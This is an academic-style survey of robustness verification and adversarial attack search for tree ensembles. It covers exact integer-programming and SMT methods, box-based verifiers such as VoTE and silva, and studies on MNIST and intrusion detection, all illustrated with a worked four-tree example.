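# Robustness verification and adversarial attack search for tree ensembles

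## Tree ensembles, adversarial inputs and the two bounds on robustness

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their outputs. A gradient boosted decision tree model (GBDT) trains them one after another, so that each new tree reduces the error left by the earlier ones. Both work on tabular data, where every input is a row of features such as a payment's amount or a network connection's duration.

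Other models now match tree ensembles in accuracy. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) compared the main model families on 1,815 datasets and found no dominant winner. GBDTs came first on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. TabFM, a pretrained model from Google Research, leads the accuracy ranking on the TabArena benchmark, but even the *TabFM* paper (Kong, Louidor Ilan et al., 2026) reports that supervised learning on tables relies primarily on tree ensembles. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) calls boosted trees a common production choice for fraud detection, where fraudsters have a reason to mislead the model.

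An adversarial example is an input that a model puts in a different class from a nearby, correctly classified input. Much of the early work on such inputs concerned neural networks, but tree ensembles have them too. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) compared several classifiers on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests were among the most accurate but also the easiest to fool. The distance an input must move before its predicted class changes measures how easy the model is to fool at that input.

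### From thresholds to a score

A decision tree sends an input from the root to a leaf through a series of comparisons. Each internal node holds one feature and one threshold. The input goes to the left child if its value for that feature is at most the threshold, and to the right child otherwise. Each leaf holds a number. The ensemble runs the input through all K trees and adds the K leaf values to get the ensemble score. In a two-class model, the sign of the score gives the class. A random forest averages the leaf values instead, which divides the sum by K and doesn't change its sign.

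A model with more than two classes has a group of trees for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, reduce this to the two-class case. They pair the correct class with one other class, flip the signs of one group's leaf values so that the sum becomes the difference between the two totals, and look for a change of sign. They repeat this for every other class and take the smallest distance as the result for the whole model.

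A model with four trees and two features, x1 and x2, is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts the positive class when its score is above 0, and the input of interest is (5,5).

| Tree | Leaf values | Value at (5,5) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | −2 if x1 ≤ 6; +2 if x1 > 6 | −2 |
| T2 | +2 if x1 ≤ 4; −2 if x1 > 4 | −2 |
| T3 | −1 if x2 ≤ 6; +1 if 6 < x2 ≤ 9; +3 if 9 < x2 ≤ 12; +4 if x2 > 12 | −1 |
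| T4 | −2 if x1 ≤ 4; +1 if 4 < x1 ≤ 6; −2 if x1 > 6 | +1 |

The score at (5,5) is −2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = −4, so the class is negative. The thresholds cut the plane into twelve rectangles, and the score is constant on each:

| | x2 ≤ 6 | 6 < x2 ≤ 9 | 9 < x2 ≤ 12 | x2 > 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| x1 > 6 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The score is therefore a step function, with a slope that is zero inside every rectangle and undefined on the borders. Moving x1 from 5 to 5.1 or 5.9 leaves the score at −4. The standard attack on a neural network computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input and steps in the direction that most worsens the prediction, so it doesn't work here.

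Estimating the gradient from a model's outputs does not help much either, and it can make the model look far safer than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained a phishing detector of 200 trees with XGBoost, a popular GBDT library. They attacked it with ZOO, which changes one feature slightly at a time and estimates a slope from the change in output. Accuracy under attack, averaged over changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, was 0.98, almost the same as on clean data. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that hurt the model, lowered that average to 0.36. The estimated slopes inside a leaf were close to zero, so ZOO moved in more or less random directions, and raising its step count from 20 to 200 made no difference. Zeng and colleagues treat gradient attacks on XGBoost as having no effect and do not count the results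 as estimates of robustness.

### Leaf boxes and leaf tuples

Since the score is constant on each rectangle, a search for adversarial examples can work with regions instead of points. The inputs that end in a given leaf form an axis-parallel region, the leaf box:

B = (l1, r1] × (l2, r2] × … × (ld, rd]

Here d is the number of features, and each end of an interval is either infinite or a threshold on the path from the root to the leaf. In the four-tree ensemble, the leaf of T3 with value +3 has a box that is unbounded in x1 and runs from 9 to 12 in x2.

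A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf from each tree. It determines all K numbers in the sum, and therefore the score. An input reaches every leaf in the tuple exactly when it lies in the intersection of the K leaves' boxes, which is also a box unless it is empty. A tuple is valid if this intersection contains an allowed input. "Allowed" may mean any input, or only inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

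The four trees have 2, 2, 4 and 3 leaves, which makes 48 tuples. Even with every input allowed, only twelve tuples are valid, one for each rectangle. For instance, no input reaches both the right leaf of T1 and the left leaf of T2, which each have the value +2, because x1 would have to be both above 6 and at most 4.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, use tuples to turn an infinite search into a finite one. The task is to find the tuple whose box is nearest to the original input, among the valid tuples whose score has the wrong sign.

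### Measuring the distance

The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the distance from an input x to its nearest adversarial example:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change δ. Researchers mostly use four norms. L0 counts the features that change, however far each one moves. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line length of δ, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that minimising L0 concentrates the change in a few features, while minimising L-infinity spreads it over many.

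In the small example, the score is positive in the rectangles where x2 is above 12, and in those where x2 is above 9 and x1 is outside the middle interval.

| Norm | r* at (5,5) | Cheapest way to a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 | x2 passes 9, x1 leaves the middle interval |
| L2 | √17, about 4.12 | the same |
| L1 | 5 | the same |
| L0 | 1 | x2 passes 12, x1 stays at 5 |

L-infinity distance is the largest change in any coordinate, so the move of 1 in x1 adds nothing to the move of 4 in x2. Staying in the middle interval would mean pushing x2 past 12, a distance of 7.

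The distance 4 is an infimum, which adversarial examples can approach but not reach. The point (4, 9) scores −1 because x2 has to exceed 9, whereas (4, 9.0001) scores +1. In their software, Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001 at such borders.

At the nearest point of a box, each feature is either at its original value or at a threshold, so r* can take only finitely many values. The thresholds lie at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from (5,5), so r* in L-infinity must be one of these.

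The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the features are scaled. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity distance of 0.05 allows each feature to move by up to a twentieth of its range. An attacker may also be unable to change some features. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can misstate their income but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. Excluding inputs that change such features from the allowed set can raise r* but cannot lower it.

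### Certificates and attacks

Computing r* exactly is NP-complete for general tree ensembles, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most methods instead compute either a lower or an upper bound on r*.

An attack searches for an adversarial example. The distance to any example it finds is an upper bound on r*, and anyone can check the example by running the model on it. Suppose a search on the four-tree ensemble returns (5, 13), where the score is +1 and the distance is 8. Then r* is at most 8, but a closer example exists at (4, 10), at a distance of 5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stress in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that a search that finds no example proves nothing about robustness.

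A certificate is a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Its proof has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance. For the small ensemble, the proof is short. Within an L-infinity distance of 4 from (5,5), x2 is at most 9, so T3 contributes at most +1. The other three trees together contribute at most −2 for any value of x1. The score is therefore at most −1, and the class cannot change. Together with the adversarial example at (4, 9.0001), this gives r* = 4.

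For real models the two bounds seldom meet, and the space between them is ignorance about r*. Either bound may be to blame. Chen and colleagues ran an attack, an exact solver and their own certificate method on the same GBDTs, with these average L-infinity distances:

| Dataset | Trees | Certificate | Exact r* | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
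| webspam | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

(The exact figure for HIGGS averages 50 inputs instead of 500, because the solver took over an hour on each.) On webspam, the two bounds alone place the average r* between 0.0005 and 0.027, a factor of 54. The exact value shows that nearly all of this gap comes from the attack, which overestimated the true distance by a factor of about 35, while the certificate reached two thirds of the true distance. The attack in this comparison used only the model's predicted labels, with no information about its trees.

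Many verifiers give only a yes-or-no answer to whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance ε of an input. Binary search turns these answers into a bound on r*. It starts with an interval that contains r*, runs the verifier at the midpoint and keeps the half that fits the answer.

For the four-tree ensemble, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 10. The answer at 5 is yes, so r* is at most 5. The answers at 2.5 and 3.75 are no, which leaves the interval from 3.75 to 5. The answer at 4.375 is yes, which lowers the upper end to 4.375. After ten questions, the interval runs from about 3.994 to 4.004. Chen and colleagues also use ten steps.

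The procedure still gives a valid certificate when the verifier sometimes answers "unknown". The search treats that answer like a yes and tries a smaller distance. The largest ε with a proven no is still a lower bound on r*, but it can be less tight. Wang and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never declares a vulnerable input safe, and complete if it also recognises every safe input as safe; a certificate requires only soundness.

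For a fixed ε and a whole test set, the two bounds become percentages. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe at that distance. The true robust accuracy is at least this high and at most the share of inputs that survive every attack tried.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, reports both bounds for network intrusion detectors. The attacker could alter 42 of 82 features, by enough to multiply a typical one by about five. A random forest provably still caught between 98.8% and 99.3% of the attack records, and an XGBoost model caught between 99.3% and 99.7%. The gap between the bounds consists of undecided records, for which the solver ran out of time or returned an input that did not fool the real model. Across all runs, there were 49 undecided records and 55 confirmed evasions.

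To Zaro's surprise, these ensembles were hard to fool, unlike the digit classifiers of Kantchelian and colleagues. One possible reason is that many splits use features the attacker cannot control, but Zaro did not test this. The result holds only for that set of allowed inputs.

### An exact method for one tree

Bounds are unnecessary for a single tree, because a method from Chen and colleagues finds r* exactly in time proportional to the size of the tree. In outline, it computes the box of every leaf, measures the distance from the input to each box, and returns the smallest distance to a leaf of the other class.

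One pass down the tree computes the boxes, starting from the root, whose box is the whole input space. When a node splits feature t at threshold η, both children inherit its box, but the left child keeps only the part of the interval for t up to η, and the right child keeps only the part from η up.

The point in a box nearest to an input keeps each feature value that already lies inside the box's interval for that feature and moves each of the others to the nearer end. The distance to the box is the size of the total move in the chosen norm. Wang and colleagues show that this works for every norm from L0 to L-infinity, so the single-tree method also works for all of them. For a tree with n leaves and d features, the method takes on the order of n × d steps. For L-infinity, Chen and colleagues remove the factor d by updating the distance while moving down the tree.

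Now take T3 alone and say that its class is positive when its leaf value is above 0. Suppose its root splits x2 at 9, the left child splits at 6 and the right child at 12. The right branch from the root has the interval (9, ∞), and the split at 12 divides this into (9, 12] and (12, ∞). The left branch gives (−∞, 6] and (6, 9]. From x2 = 5 the distances are:

| Leaf box in x2 | Value | Distance from (5,5) |
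|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | +1 | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | +3 | 4 |
| above 12 | +4 | 7 |

The input sits in the negative leaf, and the nearest positive leaf is 1 away. For T3 on its own, r* is 1.

The ensemble that contains T3 has an r* of 4. The other trees do not individually explain the difference, because each of the four trees has an r* of 1. T1 alone changes sign when x1 passes 6, T2 when x1 drops to 4, and T4 at either border.

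The method fails for a sum of trees because each leaf holds a number instead of a class, and whether that number changes the predicted class depends on the leaves the same input reaches in all the other trees. At a distance just over 1, the input can flip T1 or T2 but not both, because flipping them requires moving x1 in opposite directions. Either move also lowers T4 from +1 to −2, leaving a net gain of one point.

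Exact verification is still easy for some ensembles. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to exactly check the L-infinity robustness of ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump depends on one feature, so the ensemble's score splits into one sum per feature. In L-infinity, each feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the worst case for each can be computed separately.

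The four-tree ensemble is easy for the same reason. Although T3 and T4 have more than one split, no tree uses both x1 and x2. Under the L1 or L2 norm, the features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the others. Wang and colleagues prove that verifying even an ensemble of stumps is then as hard as knapsack, the problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

Trees that test several features along one path do not separate in this way even in L-infinity. One could in principle merge the ensemble into a single tree with a leaf for each valid tuple, and run the single-tree method on that. The merged tree has twelve leaves in the small example, but K trees with N leaves each have N^K tuples. The webspam model has 100 trees of depth 8, each with up to 256 leaves, which allows more than 10^240 tuples.

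## Exact answers from integer programming and logic solvers, from 2015

An ensemble of a hundred trees has too many leaf tuples to list, so an exact method has to describe them compactly and rule out most of them without checking each one. In a 2015 preprint, Kantchelian and colleagues did this by writing the search as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and giving it to a general-purpose solver. The same paper contains the proof that the problem is NP-complete.

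The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "u or not v or w", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues turn a list of m clauses into an ensemble of m trees, one per clause. Each logical variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means true. The tree for "u or not v or w" tests the three features one after another. Inputs that make the clause true end in leaves worth +1. The only path for inputs that make it false (u false, v true, w false) ends in a leaf worth −m.

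With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores +13, and an input that fails any of them scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a fast way to find positive scores would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input takes only one run of the model, so the problem is in NP.

It is already hard to decide whether any input, at any distance, belongs to the other class, so changing the norm doesn't make the problem easier. Limiting the trees to a depth of three doesn't either. But this is a worst-case result, and the problem may still be easy in practice for models trained on real data.

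### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues' program has a binary predicate variable for each comparison in the model, equal to 1 if the comparison is true, and a leaf variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

The four-tree ensemble has seven internal nodes but only five different comparisons, because T4 repeats those of T1 and T2. It needs five predicate variables:

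| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| p4 | x1 ≤ 4 |
| p6 | x1 ≤ 6 |
| q6 | x2 ≤ 6 |
| q9 | x2 ≤ 9 |
| q12 | x2 ≤ 12 |

An input with x1 ≤ 4 also has x1 ≤ 6, so the variables for one feature must respect the order of its thresholds:

p4 ≤ p6 and q6 ≤ q9 ≤ q12

Three settings of the p variables and four of the q variables satisfy these constraints. Together they give twelve combinations, one for each rectangle.

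More constraints tie the leaves to the comparisons. In each tree, the leaf variables must add up to 1. At the root, the predicate variable must equal the sum of the leaf variables on its "true" side. Nodes further down need only inequalities, because the input may never reach them. For T3, whose root splits at 9, with leaf variables w1 to w4 from left to right, this gives:

w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 = 1

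w1 + w2 = q9

w1 ≤ q6 ≤ 1 − w2

w3 ≤ q12 ≤ 1 − w4

Suppose x2 is 10, so that q6 and q9 are 0 and q12 is 1. The second line then sets w1 and w2 to 0, and the fourth sets w4 to 0. The first line therefore sets w3, the variable for the leaf with value +3, to 1. Because the predicate variables determine the leaf variables, Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves the solver with fewer integer variables.

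The mislabel constraint demands a score of the wrong sign. With u, v and y for the leaves of T1, T2 and T4, it reads:

−2u1 + 2u2 + 2v1 − 2v2 − w1 + w2 + 3w3 + 4w4 − 2y1 + y2 − 2y3 ≥ 1

The right-hand side is 1 because the positive class needs a score above 0 and all the leaf values are whole numbers.

Finally, the objective measures the distance from (5,5). Leaving the middle interval of x1 costs 1 in either direction, and the expression 1 + p4 − p6 has exactly these values. For x2 the distances are 0, 1, 4 and 7, and 7 − q6 − 3q9 − 3q12 produces them. Other norms need other weights:

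| Norm | Quantity to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (1 + p4 − p6) + (1 − q6) | 1 |
| L1 | (1 + p4 − p6) + (7 − q6 − 3q9 − 3q12) | 5 |
| L2, squared | (1 + p4 − p6) + (49 − q6 − 15q9 − 33q12) | 17 |
| L-infinity | z, where 1 + p4 − p6 ≤ z and 7 − q6 − 3q9 − 3q12 ≤ z | 4 |

These minima agree with the values of r* found by inspecting the rectangles.

A MILP solver finds them by branch and bound. It first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easy problem whose optimum is never higher than the true one. For L-infinity in the small example, this relaxed optimum is 1.5. The solver reaches it by setting p4 and p6 to one half, as if the input were partly on each side of both thresholds. T1 and T2 then contribute 0 each and T4 contributes −0.5, a total that no real input can reach. Next, the solver picks a fractional variable, here p4, and tries it at 0 and 1. The relaxed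 optimum is 4 in both cases. Both solutions meet the whole-number requirement, so 4 is the answer and the search ends after one branching.

The integer program grows linearly with the size of the model, but the number of branchings the solver makes can grow exponentially. Later researchers use its run times as a baseline for faster methods. The program can also include extra constraints. For example, if three binary features encode one category, a single equation ensures that exactly one is on.

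### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a greedy search for when the solver is too slow, which aims for a small L0 distance. Each step changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and the search stops when the predicted class changes.

The best change is hard to find quickly. A direct approach tries every interval of every feature and runs all the trees each time, which is slow for a model with thousands of trees. Symbolic prediction instead goes through each tree only once. It starts at the root with the original input and follows every branch the input could take if at most one feature changed, stopping wherever a second feature would have to change. At each leaf it reaches, it records the changed feature, the interval the new value must lie in, and the difference in leaf value.

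Adding up these records over all trees gives the effect of every possible single change. From (5,5), where the score is −4, they are:

| Change | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to 4 or below | 0 | +4 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| x1 above 6 | +4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| x2 between 6 and 9 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| x2 between 9 and 12 | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 above 12 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 | +1 |

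The search raises x2 above 12 and succeeds in one step. No smaller L0 distance is possible, but the new point's L-infinity distance from the original is 7, while r* is 4.

A step takes time on the order of |f| log |f|, where |f| is the number of comparisons in the model. The direct approach takes time on the order of |f| times the number of trees. The faster step made it practical to generate adversarial examples during training.

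### Telling 2s from 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues used the exact program in their comparison of seven classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each of the 784 pixels was a feature that could change freely. The tree models were 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees. The others were two linear models, a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) and an ensemble of linear classifiers. For 100 test images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change, in each of the four norms, that fooled each model.

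The two tree ensembles were the least robust models in all four norms, and in L1 and L2 the changes needed to make them misclassify an input were negligible. Accuracy does not explain this, because the random forest and the ensemble of linear classifiers had the same test error, 0.20%.

The distances for the trees and all the linear-based models are exact, but those for the neural network and the SVM come from heuristic attacks and are only upper bounds, so these two models may be less robust than they appeared. The SVM appeared to be the most robust of the seven models, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the comparison between trees and linear classifiers.

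The authors then tried to make the boosted model harder to attack, using a method they call adversarial boosting. Before training each new tree, they ran the greedy search on all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each, and added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images. Its test error was 0.20%, against 0.25% for the original boosted model, although its trees needed six levels instead of four.

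The hardened model needed larger changes to fool it than any other model when measured in L0, but it was significantly easier to fool than before hardening in L1, L2 and L-infinity. Its training examples had large changes to a few pixels, and the protection did not carry over to small changes spread across many pixels.

The solver could not finish on the hardened model, even after a day on a six-core machine. The paper therefore reports the best adversarial example the solver found within an hour, starting from the result of the greedy search. The distance to that example is only an upper bound, so closer examples may exist and the improvement in L0 is uncertain. The loss in the other norms is certain, because even the upper bound for the hardened model is below the exact distance for the original one.

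### A formula for a logic solver

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced VeriGB, a tool that checks only whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance ε. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this can be much easier than finding the nearest adversarial example.

VeriGB uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Each leaf becomes a formula requiring that all the comparisons on its path hold and that the tree's output equals the leaf's value. VeriGB joins the leaf formulas of each tree with "or", joins the trees with "and", and adds an equation that sums the trees' outputs. It also requires the input to lie within ε of the original and be classified differently. Any values that satisfy the whole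 formula are an adversarial example. The original input is robust within ε if the solver proves that no such values exist.

Two shortcuts make this practical. First, VeriGB removes every leaf whose box the perturbed input cannot reach. In the four-tree ensemble with ε = 3.5, x2 can rise to at most 8.5, so VeriGB removes the leaves of T3 worth +3 and +4, which eliminates 24 of the 48 tuples. The remaining formula has no solution. With ε = 4.5, the leaf worth +3 is reachable, and the solver can return a point such as (4, 9.2). Second, for models with several classes, VeriGB runs a separate search for each wrong class in parallel.

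Einziger and colleagues tested the tool on 200 MNIST images with ten minutes per image. Each pixel could change by 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Depth | Trees | Proven robust | Adversarial example found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

Both the depth and the number of trees affect how hard verification is, and at depth 10 with 100 trees, most images stayed undecided. Other datasets were easier to verify. On traffic signs, only 1% of images timed out even for large models, and house-price models first timed out at 500 trees.

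Shallow trees were also more robust. Among models with about the same accuracy on MNIST (95.6% to 95.8%), VeriGB proved 53% of the images robust for 100 trees of depth 4 but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. No image timed out for the deeper model, so solver failures don't explain the difference.

SMT solving is fast on some problems. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) reports that checking an XGBoost model against a single specification takes less than a second, even over the whole range of inputs.

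### Cutting the input space into boxes

Tools written for trees can work directly on leaf boxes. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, which enumerates the valid leaf tuples. It picks a leaf in one tree, then moves to the next tree and keeps only the leaves whose boxes overlap with those already chosen. In the four-tree ensemble, VoTE discards the incompatible pair of T1's right leaf and T2's left leaf as soon as it reaches them, which eliminates the twelve tuples that contain both.

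This works well when the trees use the same few features, because many combinations then contradict each other. For a vehicle-collision model with six inputs, VoTE checked 3,000 test points on a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 in 42 minutes. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the trees share few features, and enumerating all the tuples of a five-tree model was unfinished after 72 hours. Checking robustness there was feasible only when changes were limited to one window of 5 × 5 pixels at a time.

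Enumeration does more work than necessary, since many neighbouring rectangles have the same class. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduces a tool called silva that avoids some of this work. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. For each set, which in silva is a box, the tool finds the leaves its inputs can reach in each tree. It then adds up the smallest reachable leaf values across the trees, and separately the largest, to get a range of scores. If that range allows only one class, every input in the box has that class. Otherwise silva splits the box along the leaf boxes of the next tree.

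For the four-tree ensemble with ε = 3.5, the calculation takes two rounds of splitting:

| Box | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −7 to 6 |
| x1 > 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 to 1 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| x1 ≤ 6 | −2 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −7 to 2 |
| x1 ≤ 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6 | −2 | −2 | −1 to 1 | 1 | −4 to −2 |

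Silva first splits by T1, which settles the box with x1 > 6. It then splits the rest by T2, which settles the other two boxes. Every score is negative, and Silva doesn't need to split x2.

The score ranges are approximate at first but become exact once silva has split a box by every tree. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method therefore always gives a correct yes or no, given enough time and memory.

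VoTE's developers added a similar scheme to their own tool, and the two groups disagree about which tool is faster. Ranzato and Zanella found silva 1.7 times faster than VoTE on a forest of 50 trees and 6.6 times faster on a boosted model of 100. But they had trained the models anew, so the two tools did not run on identical ensembles. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, repeated the comparison with the same MNIST models and the same limit of 60 seconds per image for both:

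| Model | Time, silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, silva | Memory, VoTE | Unsolved images, silva / VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 / 0 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 / 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 / 68 |

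Each group found its own tool faster, but the 2021 comparison is better evidence because it used identical models. The speeds differed little, but silva used 755 times as much memory as VoTE on the 75-tree forest. VoTE follows one chain of splits at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees, while the published algorithm for silva keeps a partition of boxes in memory. Low memory use also makes it easy to check many images in parallel. With 32 cores, VoTE's time on the 75-tree forest fell from 7,860 to 296 seconds.

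Neither tool escapes the exponential growth. Doubling the depth-10 forest from 25 to 50 trees multiplied VoTE's time by almost 200.

### Better encodings

Much of the later progress in exact solving came from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a person to get a different decision, such as how much more income they would need to get a loan. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding the nearest adversarial example, usually with extra constraints to keep the advice realistic. Cui and colleagues had already proposed an integer program for this purpose in 2015.

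*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) reduces the number of binary variables to one for each level of each tree, which indicates whether the input goes left or right at that level. All the other variables are continuous, and the constraints force those that trace the path to be 0 or 1. A model with 100 full trees of depth 8 then needs 800 binary variables. Using one per comparison could require up to 25,500, or fewer if thresholds repeat. With this encoding, Parmentier and Vidal found optimal explanations within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on datasets with more than fifty features.

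*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares this program with other kinds of exact solver on ten datasets. The paper's own method uses constraint programming, which gives each variable a short list of possible values and removes values that have become impossible. Each numerical feature has one variable, whose value is the interval the feature lies in. The four-tree ensemble has one variable with three values and one with four.

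Constraint programming performed best overall, though not in every case. MaxSAT solvers, which require every condition to be written as a logical clause, did especially well on forests where each tree casts a single vote. The MILP remained competitive when features had a moderate number of thresholds, especially if the program could be built once and reused for many queries. These experiments concern counterfactuals under several cost functions, so the ranking may not hold for adversarial examples in L-infinity.

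### Exact results for intrusion detection

Zaro applied the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to intrusion detectors of realistic size: a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees of depth 8. The models classify flows, which are statistical summaries of network connections, and raise an alarm when a flow's score passes a threshold. Zaro set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows cause an alarm.

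Here the program checks whether any permitted change within ε brings an attack flow below the threshold, rather than minimising a distance. If the constraints have no solution, the flow counts as certified.

The threat model assumes that attackers control only what their own machine sends and when. They can therefore change 42 features, including the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, but not the victim's responses, the protocol fields or the TCP flags (control bits in each packet). Whole-number features must remain whole numbers, and a minimum cannot exceed the corresponding mean or maximum. An ε of 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature. Zaro regards 0.5, a fivefold change, as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

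At 0.2, the solver certified at least 99.8% of attack flows for the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for XGBoost. At 0.5, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. A heuristic search that tries values around the trees' thresholds lowered XGBoost's detection rate at 0.5 to 99.2%, which is 0.1 percentage points below the certified minimum, so the two runs cannot have covered exactly the same flows and constraints.

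The intrusion study and the MNIST study measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results do not necessarily conflict. The MNIST study let every pixel change and measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The intrusion study fixed nearly half the features and measured the share of flows that stayed detected within a given distance. Fixing a feature can eliminate adversarial examples entirely. If x2 cannot change in the four-tree ensemble, the only possible scores are −3 and −4, and no change to x1 produces an adversarial example.

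This fits Zaro's untested suggestion that the trees rely on features the attacker can't change. But the neural networks in the study had the same features fixed and did much worse. At 0.5, a black-box attack reduced the detection rate to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. The fixed features can explain the difference only if the trees depend on them more than the networks do. Rerunning the exact program with all 82 features free would show how much of the robustness comes from the threat model.

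The certificates also cover only altered versions of attacks that the models saw in training. When Zaro left one attack family at a time out of the training data, the random forest detected 76.2% of that family's flows on average, and XGBoost detected 40.2%.

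## The decision as a clique problem in a multipartite graph, 2019

Integer programs, logic formulas and VoTE's enumeration all search through the valid leaf tuples, but they give little indication of how many there are or which ensembles have few enough to list. In 2019, Chen and colleagues represented the ensemble as a graph whose largest cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to one another) are exactly the valid tuples, so results from graph theory limit how many there can be.

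### Building the graph

The graph shows whether any input within distance ε of the original belongs to the other class. The allowed inputs form a ball, which in the L-infinity norm is a square for two features and a d-dimensional box for d features.

Each leaf whose box meets the ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, since an input ends in only one of them, so the graph is K-partite, meaning that its nodes fall into K parts, one per tree, with no edges inside a part. A clique has at most one node from each part, so a K-clique contains exactly one leaf from every tree.

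In the four-tree ensemble with ε = 2, both features can run from 3 to 7. The two leaves of T3 above 9 are out of reach, which leaves nine nodes:

| Part | Nodes and their leaf values |
|---|---|
| T1 | x1 ≤ 6 (−2); x1 > 6 (+2) |
| T2 | x1 ≤ 4 (+2); x1 > 4 (−2) |
| T3 | x2 ≤ 6 (−1); 6 < x2 ≤ 9 (+1) |
| T4 | x1 ≤ 4 (−2); 4 < x1 ≤ 6 (+1); x1 > 6 (−2) |

These nodes give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 leaf tuples. Of the 30 pairs of nodes from different trees, 23 have an edge. The seven missing edges are all between leaves whose x1 ranges do not overlap, such as the right leaf of T1 and the left leaf of T2. Both nodes of T3 have edges to every node outside T3, because no other tree tests x2.

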